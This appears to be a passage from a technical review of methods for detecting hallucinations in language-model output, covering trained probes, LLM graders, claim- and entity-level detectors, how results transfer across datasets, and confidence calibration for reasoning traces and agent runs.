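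Researchers usually have language models do the splitting and grading. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to write claims that each contain one checkable fact and make sense alone, so "she" becomes "Curie". The model also copied the shortest passage of the answer that each claim came from. Software can then find the matching tokens and compute a confidence score from their probabilities or activations. Two claims may share tokens, as the first two do here.

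A second model, GPT-5.4 Mini, graded each claim 1 if every detail was right and 0 if any part was wrong, vague or unverifiable. The team had also tried Gemini as the grader, but it tended to mark too many claims as true. In a sample about books, it marked all 104 claims as true, so its chance-corrected agreement with a human grader was zero. GPT-5.4 Mini received reference evidence for one set of biographies but relied only on its training for the other subjects.

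### One grade for the whole answer

ProbeDrift tests long answers on two sets of news summaries (XSum and CNN/DailyMail) and one set of biomedical research questions (PubMedQA). It uses AlignScore to give each answer a single grade instead of splitting it into claims. The table shows average PRR for the middle-layer probe that did best on short answers.

| Source of the 1,800 graded answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
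|---|---|---|
| The test dataset itself | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None (sequence probability) | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On long answers, sequence probability is no better than choosing at random which answers to discard, though it was hard to beat on short ones. The best agreement scores were only 0.10 on Llama and 0.07 on Gemma. Training on matching data therefore helps more on long answers than on short ones, where the Llama probe's lead over sequence probability was 0.06. But almost all of the advantage disappears when the training data changes, and no other trained method in the comparison then exceeded 0.12. Hybrid back-off doesn't help either, because it falls back on sequence probability. On matching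 data, it lowered PRR from 0.32 to 0.20 on Llama and to 0.03 on Gemma.

The grader accounts for part of this collapse. Stacey and colleagues repeated the PubMedQA test with Llama, using GPT-5 instead of AlignScore to grade the training answers, the test answers or both.

| Training grades | Test grades | Trained on PubMedQA | Trained on nine others | Trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
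| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When GPT-5 grades both the training and test answers, the probe keeps a useful PRR after either shift. The third row is more worrying because a probe trained on GPT-5's grades predicted AlignScore's grades worse than chance, even when the training and test questions matched. The two graders must be measuring different things. For example, AlignScore gave low grades to answers that said only "yes" or "no", whereas a judge such as GPT-5 may accept them if they are right.

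Neither grader is fully reliable on long text. One of the researchers chose the better summary in each of 50 pairs from XSum and checked how often each grader agreed. On a scale where 0 is no association and 1 is perfect agreement, AlignScore got 0.32 and GPT-5 got 0.52, compared with 0.84 and 0.94 on trivia. The AlignScore results therefore probably exaggerate how badly probes transfer, while the last row may again overstate the performance of a probe that has learned GPT-5's grading tendencies. When GPT-5 graded all three long-answer tests for a probe trained on AlignScore's grades, PRR was 0.33 on matching data and between 0.08 and 0.14 on shifted data.

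### Detectors trained on long text

Scoring smaller pieces of an answer has given better results. Han, Band and colleagues (2025) used one of the simplest designs, which Shin (2026) describes in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, a set of seminar slides on their paper. A language model splits the answer into claims, and a probe scores each claim from one list of activations, taken either from the model that wrote the answer or from a smaller one. A fact-checker that searches Wikipedia or the web grades the claims used for training, but the probe doesn't need it afterwards. Han's team report that the probe performs about as well as methods that require many samples.

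*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced Uhead, the estimator that later did poorly in ProbeDrift. Uhead has about 10 million parameters. For each token, its attention inputs cover only the few tokens before it, and an extra input marks which tokens belong to the claim. The language model stays frozen, and Uhead adds about 5% to the running time, not counting the time spent splitting answers into claims.

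The team trained it on biographies that Mistral 7B wrote in response to 3,300 prompts. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims and graded them, which cost about $100. The team then tested it on new biographies and on texts about cities, films, inventions, books, artworks, landmarks and events. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve. A method that gives every claim the same score would get an area equal to the share of false claims.

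| Score | Biographies | Average of the seven other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Constant score | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Average token entropy | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| SAPLMA probe on activations | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Uhead | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Both trained estimators kept their lead on the new subjects. Uhead also transferred to other languages. A version for Gemma 2 9B that was trained only on English biographies beat the best untrained score by 0.09 in Russian, 0.10 in Chinese and 0.13 in German.

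The shifts here are much smaller than in ProbeDrift, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. All the texts describe a famous person or thing, and the same grader labels the same kind of claim throughout. In ProbeDrift the task can also change, for example from summarizing articles to recalling facts. Training Uhead on more subjects raised its result by at most 0.02 on any test.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) scores entities, such as names, dates and citations, instead of claims. Software can't extract a claim until the sentence is finished, but it can flag an invented name as soon as the model writes it. For the training data, Claude 4 Sonnet identified the entities in long answers and checked them using web search. A linear probe trained on these labels scores every token, and an entity's score is the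 highest among its tokens. Training gradually shifts emphasis from all the tokens to the highest-scoring one in each entity, because the error may lie in only part of the entity, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The untrained scores are perplexity, token entropy and a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text.

| Test | Best untrained score | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
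|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes did well on HealthBench and mathematics questions, although the training data contained neither. Their advantage was largest on long text, where the untrained scores were weakest. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results on long answers, but on trivia its linear probe scored lower than plain token entropy (0.918 against 0.938).

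Obeso and colleagues also tested whether short answers, which are cheaper to label, could replace long ones as training data. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 AUROC below probes trained on long text, however many examples they were trained on. On short answers, probes trained on long text trailed those trained on short answers by less than 0.05. Someone who can label only one kind of answer should therefore probably label long ones. The labeled answers need not come from the same model, since probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when applied to another model's text.

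Even with an AUROC of 0.905, the LoRA probe makes many mistakes. At a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, it catches 72% of the invented ones in LongFact answers. In a text with 50 entities, five of them invented, it would flag on average 3.6 invented entities and 4.5 correct ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

Imperfect labels limit both the training and the test. In a sample of 50 entities, a person agreed with Claude's label 84% of the time. When the team planted errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia, the labelling process found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The team counts an entity as invented if the search finds too little information about it, so a probe could raise its score somewhat by recognizing obscure names. The method can also miss errors in how real things are related, such as a discovery credited to the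 wrong scientist, because the sentence may contain no invented entity.

Stacey and colleagues tested the published LoRA probe for Llama 3.1 8B on their long answers and got an average PRR of −0.02. They treated each complete answer as one entity and gave it the score of its highest-scoring token. The probe was trained for a very different task, detecting invented entities, and a summary can contradict its article without inventing a name. The result is a good reason not to use an entity detector as a general quality score, but it is weak evidence of how well the detector finds invented entities.

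### Training on short answers and scoring claims

Labelled claims take more work to collect than labelled short answers, which already exist in large numbers. Srey and colleagues tested whether short answers are enough to train a probe. They first compared 19 types of probe input on seven short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice datasets, using five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Earlier papers had often changed the inputs, the training data and the probe together, so it was hard to tell which change had caused an improvement.

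The inputs fall into four groups: activations and statistics computed from them, token probabilities, attention patterns, and combinations of these. With a linear probe and matching data, the simplest inputs did best. Activations averaged over all layers and tokens had an average AUROC of 0.828, and the lookback ratio, which measures how much the model attends to the prompt rather than to its own answer, had 0.824. Larger probes improved results for weak inputs but added little for strong ones, and they generally transferred worse.

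Performance became useful at around 128 to 256 graded answers, and adding more brought modest gains. That range was measured only on short answers, and for ranking rather than calibration. Even the best-calibrated input had an average ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of only 0.756.

The order changed when the probes moved to a different type of question. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen3-8B.

| Input to the linear probe | New dataset, same type of question | Different type of question |
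|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Average activations | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |

Internal variance consists of three numbers: token entropy and two measures of how much the activations differ from layer to layer. A probe with only three inputs can learn little that is specific to one dataset, which probably explains why it transfers so well. For Gemma 3 12B, compressed inputs of this kind also transferred better than raw activations, though the exact ranking was different.

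The team then trained probes on about 7,000 of these short answers and applied them to claims from long texts. Three models wrote up to 512 tokens about each of 500 people and things, in nine domains: two sets of biographies and the seven subjects that Shelmanov's team had used. Each domain supplied roughly 500 to 1,000 claims. For comparison, the team also trained probes on 256 claims from the first set of biographies and computed several scores that need no training. The table gives the best AUROC in each group of methods, averaged over the other eight domains.

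| Model that wrote the text | Probe trained on short answers | Probe trained on 256 biography claims | Untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.687 | 0.641 | 0.684 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.615 | 0.594 | 0.627 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.664 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

No class of method scored best throughout. The averages have standard errors of about 0.01, so the differences between the first and last columns could easily be noise. Choosing the best method in each group after the test also inflates all three scores. The best untrained scores came from the raw token scores or the average token entropy of a single answer, which took almost no extra computation. Semantic entropy, which needed five samples, scored nearly as well on Qwen and Gemma but fell behind on Llama.

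These untrained results are much better than the near-chance results in ProbeDrift. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* also reports that output probability and entropy alone don't reliably beat guessing on long answers. Token probabilities seem more useful when a score covers only the words of one claim, though an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7 is still modest.

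Probes did better than untrained scores when they were trained on matching labels, meaning labels for claims from the same kind of answers. On the first set of biographies, the best probe trained on 256 claims from that set had an AUROC of 0.782 for Qwen, compared with 0.719 for the best untrained score. The probe's lead was 0.031 for Gemma and 0.018 for Llama. Combining existing scores has also improved the ranking of claims in long answers when developers had matching labels.

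For Qwen, that best probe's score fell to 0.647 on the second set of biographies, although the prompts were almost identical ("Tell me a paragraph bio of" and "Tell me a bio of" someone). The two sets covered different people and were graded differently. The grader, GPT-5.4 Mini, had reference evidence only for the first set, and it accepted 33% of Qwen's claims in that set and 67% in the second. The change in grading may therefore explain part of the probe's apparent failure to transfer.

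Shelmanov's estimators probably did so much better than untrained scores on the same subjects partly because they were trained on so many claims. The test texts contained about 24 claims each, so the thousands of training biographies probably contained tens of thousands of claims. A few hundred labels can be enough for short answers but may not be enough for claims on new subjects.

Results for single subjects are also uncertain because errors can be rare. Only 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were wrong.

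As with short answers, a detector can use activations from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. On Qwen3-8B's claims, the best probe trained on short answers reached 0.694 using activations from the smaller Qwen3-4B, slightly above the 0.687 from Qwen3-8B's own activations. Gemma's activations on the same text gave 0.643.

### Reasoning traces and agent runs

A long piece of reasoning with one final answer is easier to grade than a biography, because the final answer is right or wrong. Detecting errors automatically can still be difficult. Srey and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B to answer multiple-choice questions directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after reasoning step by step. Probes usually did worst with one sentence of reasoning. They did better with step-by-step reasoning, but often still worse than with direct answers. On mathematics, step-by-step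 reasoning made Gemma more accurate and its errors easier to detect.

One possible cause is that averaging over the whole response dilutes the information about the answer. To test this, the team averaged over the answer's tokens alone, which helped some probes that use activations but badly hurt several that use probabilities. In its mathematics test, Obeso's team scored each complete solution by its most suspicious token. The linear probe beat semantic entropy by 0.071 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but was slightly behind on the 8-billion-parameter version, at 0.845 against 0.852.

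Agents add another difficulty because they take many steps, such as searching, running code and editing files, and each step depends on earlier ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that calibrated confidence in each step doesn't give calibrated confidence in the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If failures are independent, only 35% of runs are free of errors. If the same 10% of runs fail at every step, 90% of runs are free of errors. A confidence of 0.9 at each step is calibrated in both cases. The team found that errors at different steps were related in real runs of up to 50 steps by four models.

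At checkpoints during the runs, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Measuring calibration across all the checkpoints together could hide overconfidence late in a run. For example, if runs given 70% confidence at step 5 succeed 80% of the time, but those given 70% at step 40 succeed 60% of the time, the pooled success rate may be 70%, which looks perfectly calibrated.

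A trained estimator could use the whole history of a run. Lin and colleagues describe a recent method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, that computes a confidence from features of the complete run and has been tested on eight benchmarks. But a score computed after the run ends can't stop a harmful action during it. Some failures also come from faulty tools or changes in the environment, which can't be detected from the model's activations until the model has seen their effects.
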